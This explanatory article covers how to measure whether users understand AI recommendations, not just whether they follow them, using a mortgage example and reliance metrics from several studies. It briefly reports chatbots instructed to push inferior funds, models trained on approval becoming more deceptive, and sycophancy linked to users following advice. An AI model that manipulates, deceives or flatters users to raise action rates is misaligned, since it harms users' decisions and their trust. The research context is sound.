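# Measuring whether users understand an AI recommendation, and not only whether they acted on it

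## What it means to act on advice and what it means to understand it

An AI adviser is a system that recommends a course of action and leaves the decision to the user, such as a chatbot that suggests seeing a doctor or a pension tool that proposes a mix of funds. Builders and researchers often judge these systems by the action rate, which is the share of users who did what the adviser recommended, according to a log or the users' own reports. Comprehension is what a user can correctly state or infer about a recommendation, as shown by answers that someone can mark. A user can act on advice without understanding it, and can also understand advice but decide against it.

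Whether an AI system is an adviser depends on who decides. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to explain the EU's AI Act, describe recommendations as suggestions for specific actions, products or services. If software applies a recommendation automatically, the guidelines count it as a decision. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes five human roles, from operating a tool to observing a system that acts by itself within agreed limits. A person using an AI adviser has the middle role, which Mills calls consultant. The AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the human decides. In the next role, the AI prepares the action and the human approves it.

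Users may not think carefully about a decision even when it is left to them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people in the UK, aged 18 to 40, who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based on AI output alone, although 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information.

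### An invented mortgage

In this invented example, a borrower has an interest-only mortgage of £180,000, so the monthly payments cover the interest but don't reduce the debt. The rate is 5.4%, with four years left on the fixed term. An AI adviser recommends switching to a new deal at 4.4%, also fixed for four years. The old lender charges £3,600 for leaving early, and the new lender would also charge for moving to another deal before the four years are up. For simplicity, neither lender charges a borrower who repays the loan because of a sale, there are no other fees, and the £3,600 would have earned nothing elsewhere.

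A rate one percentage point lower on £180,000 saves the borrower £1,800 a year, or £150 a month. Over 48 months that is £7,200 in interest, which leaves a net gain of £3,600 after the £3,600 exit charge. The borrower recovers the charge after £3,600 ÷ £150 = 24 months. A borrower who switches and then sells after *m* months, within the four years, ends up with £150 × *m* − £3,600. Selling after one year loses £1,800, selling after two breaks even, and selling after three gains £1,800.

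Someone who understands this recommendation should be able to state four things about it:

| Component | What it covers | In the mortgage example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | What the user stands to gain | £150 a month less in interest |
| Downsides | What the user pays, gives up or risks | The £3,600 exit charge and a new four-year lock-in |
| Missing information | Facts that bear on the decision and that the adviser did not have or did not use | Whether the borrower plans to sell |
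| Lapse conditions | A date, event or change of facts after which the recommendation no longer holds | The offer expires after 14 days; the borrower will sell within 24 months |

The sale appears in two rows because it is both missing information and a lapse condition. When the adviser gave the advice, it did not know whether the borrower planned to sell. The borrower can also use the sale later, as a rule for when the advice no longer applies. If the borrower had typed "no plans to sell" at the start, the adviser would have had the missing information. But the advice would still lapse if, nine days later and before the borrower had signed anything, an employer offered the borrower a job in another city that would mean selling within the year.

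Medicine labels have long posed a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires makers of nonprescription medicines to test whether ordinary people understand the label. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) suggests that the main messages to test can include what the drug is for, its warnings, and when to stop using it. These correspond fairly well to benefits, downsides and lapse conditions.

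An AI adviser has some facts about the user and lacks others, and the user may not know which. Printed labels don't raise this problem in the same way, because readers know that a label contains nothing about them and that they must supply the missing fact when it says "do not use if you have diabetes". In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the UK public consult chatbots about written medical scenarios, then closely read a random sample of 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the chatbot needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

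### Five steps from advice to result

A recommendation affects someone's life in five steps. The user sees the advice, understands it, applies it to their own case, acts, and gets a result. Measuring one step gives weak evidence about the others.

A user has to see the right answer before understanding it, but its presence in a transcript is poor evidence that the user came away with it. The study by Bean and colleagues had 1,298 participants, some of whom used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all old models by now). Depending on the model, the chatbot mentioned at least one relevant medical condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants using the chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Misunderstanding may not explain the whole gap. The chatbots suggested a little over two conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the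 suggestions were correct, so a participant could have understood every word and still chosen the wrong condition.

The second step, understanding, covers at least two abilities. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (XAI is explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems intelligible to people), distinguish "comprehension", knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something. Each ranges from shallow to deep, and a person can have one without the other. A native English speaker chooses correctly between "I eat" and "I am eating" but may be unable to state the rule. Conversely, someone who has read widely about spinning wheels, fibres and twist may still spin yarn badly.

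In the mortgage example, shallow comprehension is knowing that the payment falls by £150. A borrower with deeper comprehension understands why it takes 24 months for the saving to cover the charge, and so can work out that a charge of £4,800 would have taken 32. Shallow enabledness is being able to fill in the form and switch. Deeper enabledness is being able to reconsider the decision when the facts change. If the lender replaces the offer with one at 4.7%, the saving drops to £105 a month, the borrower needs just over 34 months to recover the charge, and the gain over four years shrinks to £1,440. A borrower with deeper enabledness can work this out and then decide whether £1,440 is worth another lock-in.

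Comprehending something and being able to do it are hard to separate in practice. Buschmeier and colleagues argue that people rarely become highly able to do something complex while comprehending almost nothing of it, and that people show comprehension only through something they do, such as summarising or explaining. A question like "what happens if you sell after a year?" draws on both. The definition of comprehension at the start of this section is therefore somewhat wider than theirs. It includes what users can work out as well as what they can recite, but not what they decide. Psychologists use the term "inert knowledge" for knowledge that a person has and could use but does not, perhaps because they fail to recognise the occasion. For example, a borrower might state all four components correctly and still let the 14 days run out.

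Understanding a recommendation is also different from understanding the model that produced it or the explanation that accompanies it. Studies of explainable AI often test whether people understand the model, for instance by asking them to predict its behaviour. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that such tests do not directly establish whether people have understood the explanation they read. A borrower can know that switching and then selling after a year would cost £1,800 without knowing how a language model works.

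Feeling that one understands advice is different from understanding it or acting on it. Researchers usually measure this feeling by asking people to rate their own understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, tested whether text written by a language model helps people with the charts and images that XAI methods produce. The added text raised "perceived understanding" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. These ratings measure how clear the material felt, but they don't show whether readers could have answered a question about the chart correctly. Self-ratings also call for caution because of the long-known "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel that they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies this idea to advice from chatbots.

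Next, the user has to apply the advice to their own case. The FDA treats this as a separate skill with its own kind of study. In a label comprehension study, participants may answer questions about a made-up person. In a self-selection study, as described in the FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), they decide whether the drug is suitable for themselves, so the right answer depends on their own medical history. If people with diabetes should not take the drug, a participant with diabetes who chooses it has decided wrongly, even if they can repeat the warning. A participant can also understand the label and knowingly make an exception to it. The guidance gives the example of a 54-year-old who knows that the label restricts the drug to people aged 55 and over, but thinks it is fine to take because their birthday is less than a month away.

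The borrower shows comprehension by saying "selling within 24 months wipes out the gain," and application by saying "We've talked about moving nearer my mother next spring, so this isn't for us." Only the borrower can apply the advice in this example, because the adviser never knew about the possible move.

The FDA warns that label comprehension data do not predict how consumers will use a drug, and in later guidance it is nearly as cautious about self-selection studies. For evidence of what people do with a medicine, it points manufacturers to a further kind of study, the actual use study.

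Whether a user acted on advice is roughly a yes-or-no question for a mortgage, but less so for advice that people can follow partway. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed South Koreans with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then showed them an AI-generated portfolio and let them revise. 81% revised, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, but on average the revisers moved only about halfway. The action rate for this experiment could therefore be high or low, depending on how far participants must move to count as having acted.

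The experiment also shows that what people do with advice can be only loosely related to what they believe about it. Some participants wrongly thought that their own first portfolio was better than the recommended one on every measure. They revised by as much as everyone else, but less of the change went in the direction of the advice. The researchers asked about this belief after the decision, so it may be partly a result of what people had just done. Half of the participants received a short rationale along with the numbers, and it made no detectable difference to how far they followed the recommendation. The final portfolios cannot show whether the rationale improved their understanding.

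Users can follow an AI's advice at a high rate without any measurable benefit. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of this group said they had followed its advice, but the group's well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted with the AI about hobbies. This is weak evidence that the advice was bad, because general well-being is a blunt measure and one conversation about a career may not change it even if every suggestion was sound.

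Luck also affects results. One borrower can state all four components and switches with no plan to sell, but then divorces and has to sell ten months later, ending up £2,100 worse off than if they had not switched. Another understands none of the components, switches because the button was green, stays for the full four years and gains £3,600.

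## What the share of users who act can and cannot show

Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions compute action rates in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same people.

### Three ways to compute it

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and defines two common measures. The agreement share, which the paper calls the "agreement fraction", is the share of all decisions in which the user's final choice matches the AI's advice. The switch share is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the user then changed to agree with it.

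Suppose an AI adviser recommends a new mortgage deal to 100 borrowers, 60 of whom had already decided to take it. All 60 go ahead, and so do 10 of the 40 who had decided against it. The agreement share is 70 ÷ 100 = 70%, and the switch share is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. The adviser changed ten decisions, but the agreement share alone doesn't show that.

Calculating the switch share requires a record of what each person decided before seeing the advice. Most of the experiments in the review asked for that first decision, but an adviser in everyday use rarely does, so its logs usually show only an agreement share. Asking could also change the result, because people tend to anchor on their first estimate and adjust it too little. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this tendency among the reasons people underuse advice.

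For advice that takes the form of a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Someone who first estimates 10, sees advice of 20 and settles on 16 gives the advice a weight of (16 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. A final answer of 8 gives −0.2, because the person moved away from the advice. If the first estimate was also 20, the formula divides by zero, so people who agreed with the adviser from the start drop out of the average. The formula is worth checking in each study, because Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would turn 0.6 into 1.67.

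The measure is widely used, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 independent samples. But different patterns of behavior can produce the same average. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. That person's average weight is 0.3, the same as someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice. Love and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole distribution as well as the mean.

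In the South Korean pension experiment, Choi and colleagues extended the weight of advice to whole portfolios by measuring how far each person moved along the straight line from their first portfolio to the recommended one. The average was 0.51 among people who revised their portfolios, and 0.41 when the 77 people who changed nothing are counted as zeros. The measure leaves out changes that the advice never suggested, which the researchers calculated made up close to half of the average revision (in squared length).

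### The case for counting actions

Action rates are easy to collect from logs, which record real decisions and can cover every user, including those who would never answer a questionnaire. What people say about an adviser can be a poor guide to how they use it. Love and colleagues cite experiments in which people's stated trust in an automated aid differed considerably from their behaviour. They argue that a radiographer's diagnosis, which leads to treatment, matters far more than what the radiographer says about the software.

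Logs also make experiments easy to run. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers at Meta developed 15 versions of a social chatbot. To test an update after launch, they typically gave the new model to a random 10% of traffic and the current model to another 10%, then compared how much the two groups used the chatbot over a week. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the update changed behaviour. Testing comprehension at each update would cost more and reach fewer people.

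Behavioural data can help locate confusion. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), a review of how financial firms check that customers understand them, describes a firm that used website analytics to find where customers got stuck during a sale. After the firm tested improvements, customers needed fewer clicks and made fewer helpline calls.

A log covers only what happens inside the product, though. A pension provider can see whether a customer changed funds, but if a chatbot suggests that a user talk to their manager about workload, its developers have to ask the user whether they did.

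### People who would have acted anyway

Users can follow an AI's advice at a high rate even when it has almost no influence on them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares the plans that clinicians chose with and without AI advice for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one version of the experiment, the AI named plans to avoid. When this advice was good, clinicians avoided those plans 95.0% of the time with it and 94.8% without it. When the AI wrongly warned against high-quality plans, avoidance rose from 84.5% to 95.9%. Clinicians therefore followed the good and bad advice about equally often, although only the bad advice had a noticeable effect.

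Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, made the same comparison for investments in an experiment at the University of Bayreuth. Each participant chose how much of a fixed income to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 45 units at a time, A leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units per purchase before any growth, and B leaves (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. For someone investing 100 units, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2. Changes in the index affect both funds equally, so one fund was better for each participant whatever the market did.

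Some participants chose a fund alone, and others first consulted an adviser: a chatbot running GPT-5 mini, the same chatbot presented as their bank's, or another participant. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser to promote either the better or the worse fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the worse fund when the adviser promoted it |
|---|---|---|
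| Chatbot | 87.2% | 65.6% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 64.8% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 51.2% |
| No adviser (for comparison) | 63.7% | 36.3% |

When the chatbot gave good advice, 87.2% of people acted on it, but 63.7% chose the better fund with no advice. The advice therefore accounts for about 24 percentage points of the 87.2%.

The action rate looks even less informative when participants are split by how much they invested, because it was highest among the people who needed the chatbots least. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% found the better fund unaided, and 93% to 95% chose it when one of the chatbots promoted it. Among those who invested less, only 28.1% found it unaided, and 74% to 86% chose it with a chatbot's help.

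### Persuasion and refusal

Nearly two-thirds of participants took the worse fund when a chatbot promoted it. The chatbot promoted that fund because it was instructed to. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time. Even among larger investors, who mostly chose well on their own, fewer than half picked the better fund after a chatbot had promoted the other one.

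Presenting the chatbot as the bank's and telling participants that the bank might earn a bonus from their choice made no detectable difference. Participants did not learn which fund would earn the bonus, so a more specific warning might have worked better. However, Greubel and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, on sponsored products, in which explicit disclosure did not significantly weaken a chatbot's influence.

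The researchers also had GPT-5 mini score each conversation from 1 to 9 for persuasiveness. The chatbots averaged 6.2, and the human advisers, who were also participants, averaged 4.7. Each extra point was associated with a 6.6 percentage point higher chance that the participant chose the promoted fund. This analysis was exploratory, and some of the text GPT-5 mini scored was its own output. The scores are consistent with the main result, in which the chatbots steered people more strongly than the human advisers did, towards both good and bad choices.

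About a third of participants rightly turned down the chatbot's bad advice, which lowered the share who acted on it. A borrower who turns down a new mortgage deal because they expect to move next spring also lowers the share who act, but may have understood the advice better than anyone who accepted it.

People also refuse advice for bad reasons. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their own first portfolio beat the recommended one on both return and risk, but only 3% had one that did. The adviser may be partly to blame for some refusals, because people know the reasons for their own judgement but often not the reasons behind the advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives this as another possible explanation for why people discount advice. Metrics that account for whether the advice was correct can separate wise refusals from mistaken ones,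 but an action rate counts every refusal as a failure.

### What people say they did

The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice had to rely on users' own reports of whether they followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of the advice conversation or to the control chat about hobbies. The versions differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, practical advice, and whether the chatbot had personal information about the participant. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

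People reported following advice about problems more often than advice about hobbies, but the 16-point gap doesn't measure how many acted because of the advice. Someone who had already booked a doctor's appointment before the chatbot suggested one could truthfully report following the suggestion. Measuring the advice's effect on action would require a comparison group of people with similar problems who received no advice. The researchers also warn that participants might misremember what they did or give the answer that makes them look good.

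The advised group as a whole had no better well-being at the end than the control group, but its members who said they had followed the advice showed larger gains than those who had not. The same pattern appeared in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. A company that only compared followers with non-followers among its own users might mistake this difference for proof that its advice works. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better, or perhaps some people answer positively whether they are asked about following advice or about their well-being.

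Giving the chatbot access to personal information raised the share of participants who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, possibly because the advice fitted their circumstances better. An exploratory analysis also linked flattery by the chatbot to more participants saying they followed its advice. The study did not assign participants to a flattering chatbot, so flattery may not be the cause, and the overall measure of sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them) showed no clear link. Better tailoring and more flattery could each raise an action rate, and a developer could not tell from the rate alone which had done so.

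People were not much more selective when the stakes were high. More than 60% reported following advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes. They may have thought hard about it first, but the trial did not test whether they could explain the advice or say when it would be wrong for them.

### Acting without understanding

The pension experiment gives some indirect evidence about how well people judge whether advice suits them. Choi and colleagues randomly gave participants one of two recommendations, which different models had produced from the same product information. GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation put 30% of the money into one very-high-risk fund, and GPT-4o's put 5% there. Participants did not know which model had advised them. The two groups followed their recommendations to a similar extent, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into their final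 portfolios.

Participants who received the riskier recommendation ended up with portfolios that had an expected annual return 1.2 percentage points higher and volatility 2.1 points higher, with no detectable difference in return relative to risk. The recommendations were assigned at random, so the groups should have started with much the same appetite for risk. Some participants may have understood the risk and been content with either level. Others may have taken on more risk without noticing, and their portfolios would look the same.

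The estimated carry-over was 41% among people who also received the written rationale and 32% among those who did not. In a study of this size, that difference could be chance, though a modest real effect is also possible. Even a clear effect would have been hard to interpret. A rationale that helps people understand a recommendation could make some more willing to follow it and others less, leaving the average unchanged.

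The FCA surveyed 38 financial firms in September 2025 and reported in March 2026 that several still relied on sales data or the absence of complaints to show that customers understood. It concluded that this "does not provide reliable assurance", even allowing for a firm's size and complexity. The mortgage example suggests why a lack of complaints is weak evidence. A borrower who has not noticed the new four-year lock-in has no reason to complain about it until they try to leave the deal, which may be years after the sale. As an example of better practice, the FCA describes a small firm that phoned customers after a sale to ask about their monthly payments, the length of the term and what to do if they fell behind.

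Advice can also reduce how much people find out for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives advice and then decides whether gathering more information is worth the effort. As an invented example, suppose a borrower has a 50% chance of making the right choice, and spending an evening reading the paperwork would raise it to 95%. The borrower will read only if it improves that chance by at least 20 percentage points. Without advice, reading adds 45 points, so the borrower reads. After advice from a system that is right 80% of the time, reading would add only 15 points, so the borrower skips it and follows the advice.

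If every borrower reasons like this, the action rate is 100% and the share of correct decisions falls from 95% to 80%. The borrowers behave sensibly, given how much they value their evenings, but they make more mistakes and know less about the mortgages they sign. The paper recommends that evaluations track how people gather information as well as what they choose.

### Training an adviser on approval or action

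Developers can use data on what people approve of or act on to train an adviser as well as to judge it. The adviser then learns to produce whatever increases approval or action. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models behaved this way even when the researchers explicitly told them to stay truthful. Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, so the effects may differ in size in a live product.

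*Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of training that rewards replies people like in the short term. It cites updates that OpenAI withdrew because they had made its models too flattering.

Approval may be less to blame than this suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These were small models with published training recipes, and the study does not show what happens when a company keeps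 retraining an adviser on its own customers' behaviour.

*CharacterFlywheel* shows that training on predicted approval can fail even by the developers' own standard. The developers trained their chatbot using a reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. But when real users tried version 12, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9% and its breadth barely changed. The developers now treat a rate above 65% as a warning sign. Measuring what users did exposed the problem, so the episode also supports using action data.

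*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that training on shoppers' behaviour substantially improved an agent's recommendations, and that training on the criticisms and preferences shoppers expressed in conversation made it better at dealing with their concerns. Shoppers often know what they want from a pair of shoes, so their choices are some evidence of whether a recommendation suited them. A mortgage application is less informative, because the log entry is the same whether the borrower never noticed the £3,600 exit charge or worked out that the deal takes 24 months to break even. If mentioning the charge put some borrowers off, an adviser trained only on applications would learn to leave it out.

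## Counting whether users followed good advice and rejected bad advice

Researchers usually improve on an action rate by accounting for whether the advice was right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need cases with known answers, such as scans with a confirmed diagnosis, and preferably a record of what people thought before they saw the advice.

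They get that record by asking for each decision twice. A participant decides alone, sees the AI's advice, then keeps or changes the first answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a protocol like this.

### Eight combinations

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Suppose that participants make 200 yes-or-no judgements about whether a new mortgage would save a fictional borrower money. The researchers know when each borrower will sell, so they know the right answers. The table shows how the 200 judgements might divide among the eight combinations, along with the labels that three schools of research give them.

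| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 100 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
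| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 42 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 18 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

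The participants were right in 120 cases (60%) before they saw the advice and in 150 (75%) afterwards. The AI was right in 160 (80%). The final decisions matched the advice in 174 cases (87%).

The traditional view compares only the advice and the final decision. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 32 of the 40 cases where it was wrong, an over-reliance rate of 80%. They under-relied in 18 of the 160 cases where it was right, or 11%. But in 20 of the 32 cases of over-reliance, the participant had already made the same mistake alone, so the advice may have reassured them but didn't change their answer.

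The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets aside the cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start. It uses two rates, whose formal definitions *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the user was wrong and the AI right = 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the user was right and the AI wrong = 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40

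A perfect user scores 1 on both rates. Someone who accepts everything scores 1 for following good advice and 0 for rejecting bad advice, and someone who ignores everything scores the reverse, so both rates are needed to show how well people tell good advice from bad. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 70% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong. They could hardly tell the difference, which the 87% agreement share does not show.

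The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues (also 2023), labels all eight combinations by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Its terms can mislead, because a user who corrects a mistake by taking good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", which the other two views count as a success. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the dominance view also measures the strength of the influence with odds ratios, while the appropriateness view uses proportions.

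The same term can have several formulas. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers that users changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. That gives 12 ÷ 80 = 15% for the same data that produced 80% above. (The appendix also misprints the formula for relative self-reliance.) An over-reliance figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports its denominator.

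### Why final accuracy is not enough

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people rejected bad advice. If the participants in the example had accepted every piece of advice, their accuracy would have risen from 75% to 80%, but their relative self-reliance would have fallen to zero.

When an AI is usually right, following it more often tends to raise accuracy even if people get no better at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Participants who saw the two assessments separately followed the advice more often when the assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time either way. Written explanations improved accuracy, but they also did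 so by making people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The two relative rates can reveal problems that a rise in accuracy does not show. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They answered alone, saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so they were much better at telling good advice from bad than the participants in the invented example.

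But the physicians did badly when wrong advice seemed to have a source behind it. They kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the physicians were not randomly assigned to see convincing or unconvincing sources. The rates also don't show whether the physicians misread the sources or the sources appeared to support the wrong answer. A designer would need to know which, since reading the sources more carefully would fix only the first problem.

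### What the 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on which measures to use. Of the 22 studies, 16 measured final accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 under-reliance. Ten studies used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

In 20 of the studies the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers, doing tasks such as identifying birds, solving mazes or spotting fake hotel reviews. They often had little at stake. A borrower choosing a mortgage may also be a novice, but has £3,600 to lose and may spend an evening on the decision. It is hard to say whether that borrower would rely on advice more or less wisely than these participants did.

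Only four of the studies recorded understanding, which the review classes as a subjective rating of how well the user understands how the system works or makes decisions. The reviewers selected studies for their objective measures of reliance, so tests of comprehension may be more common elsewhere. Still, the studies that looked most carefully at whether people used AI advice well rarely recorded what those people understood.

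### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems, which are following the AI too much or too little overall and following it in the wrong cases.

The 200 mortgage judgements show how this can cause confusion. The participants did better than they would have alone but worse than the AI, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But in 32 of their 50 final errors, they agreed with wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

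To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues start with the switch share, which they call the reliance level. Here it is 54 ÷ 80 = 67.5%. They then compare the participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the best use of it. Suppose the information is good enough to show who is right in every disagreement:

- The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 60 disagreements where it is right and keeps the human answer in the other 20. Final accuracy is 180 ÷ 200 = 90%.
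- If the ideal decision-maker could follow the AI only 54 times, as the participants did, all 54 would be cases where the AI was right. Accuracy would be (100 + 54 + 20) ÷ 200 = 87%.
- The participants, who also followed it 54 times, reached 75%.

The participants fell 15 percentage points short of the ideal 90%. They lost three of those points by following the AI slightly too rarely and the other 12 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by 10 points, the most that teamwork could have added to the 80% that the AI achieved alone, which gives losses of 0.3 and 1.2.

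The result depends on whether people could have told who was right. If nothing in the cases had helped them tell, the ideal decision-maker would have followed the AI in all 80 disagreements, because it was right in 60 of them. The best possible accuracy would have been 80%, and the participants' only mistake would have been choosing their own answer over the AI's. Real cases usually fall somewhere between this extreme and one where people could always tell who was right, and researchers have to estimate where from limited data.

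Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a US law school admission test with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, not from following it too often. Telling such users how accurate the AI is overall might therefore not help much. They need to know when it is likely to fail, which is closer to knowing a recommendation's lapse conditions.

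Another reanalysis looked at predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. People who decided before seeing the advice had less reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but slightly more discrimination loss, so the two-step protocol may change the behaviour it measures. The framework also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't fit the pension experiment, where most people moved only partway towards the AI's answer.

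### Whether the advice changed anything

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) focus on how much advice changes people's decisions. They object that relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance use only a fraction of the data, which makes the estimates less certain. In the dermatology study, for example, relative self-reliance was estimated from 48 of 736 decisions.

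They propose odds ratios calculated over all the cases. Their measure of automation bias compares how often people give up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they keep it, which in the mortgage example gives (12 ÷ 188) ÷ (8 ÷ 192) = 1.53. Self-anchoring bias compares how often people reject right advice with how often they switch to it, which gives (18 ÷ 182) ÷ (42 ÷ 158) = 0.37. A ratio above 1 means the harmful behaviour is more common. The paper equates an automation bias of 1 with a relative self-reliance of 0, but its own formula gives 0.5. Including all the cases adds little here, since dividing 12 by 8 gives 1.5.

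Their Influence Index is more useful for detecting an AI that people agree with but don't need. It is the agreement between the final decisions and the advice minus the agreement between the first decisions and the advice, with both adjusted for chance. If "yes" and "no" were equally common throughout the 200 cases, chance would produce 50% agreement. The adjusted agreement would then rise from (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 0.20 to (87 − 50) ÷ 50 = 0.74, giving an index of 0.54.

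Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with more than 15,000 decisions. In one, 12 radiologists examined 120 MRI scans of knees, and their final decisions agreed with the AI 71% of the time. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for fractures in 12 spinal X-rays and agreed with it 72% of the time. Although the agreement rates were almost identical, the Influence Index was zero for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists. The radiologists changed their answers in 6% of cases and the orthopaedists in 24%. The radiologists' exact zero is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by type of radiologist and AI support gives small positive values, from 0.03 to 0.18. The difference between the groups is still large, but the X-ray study was tiny.

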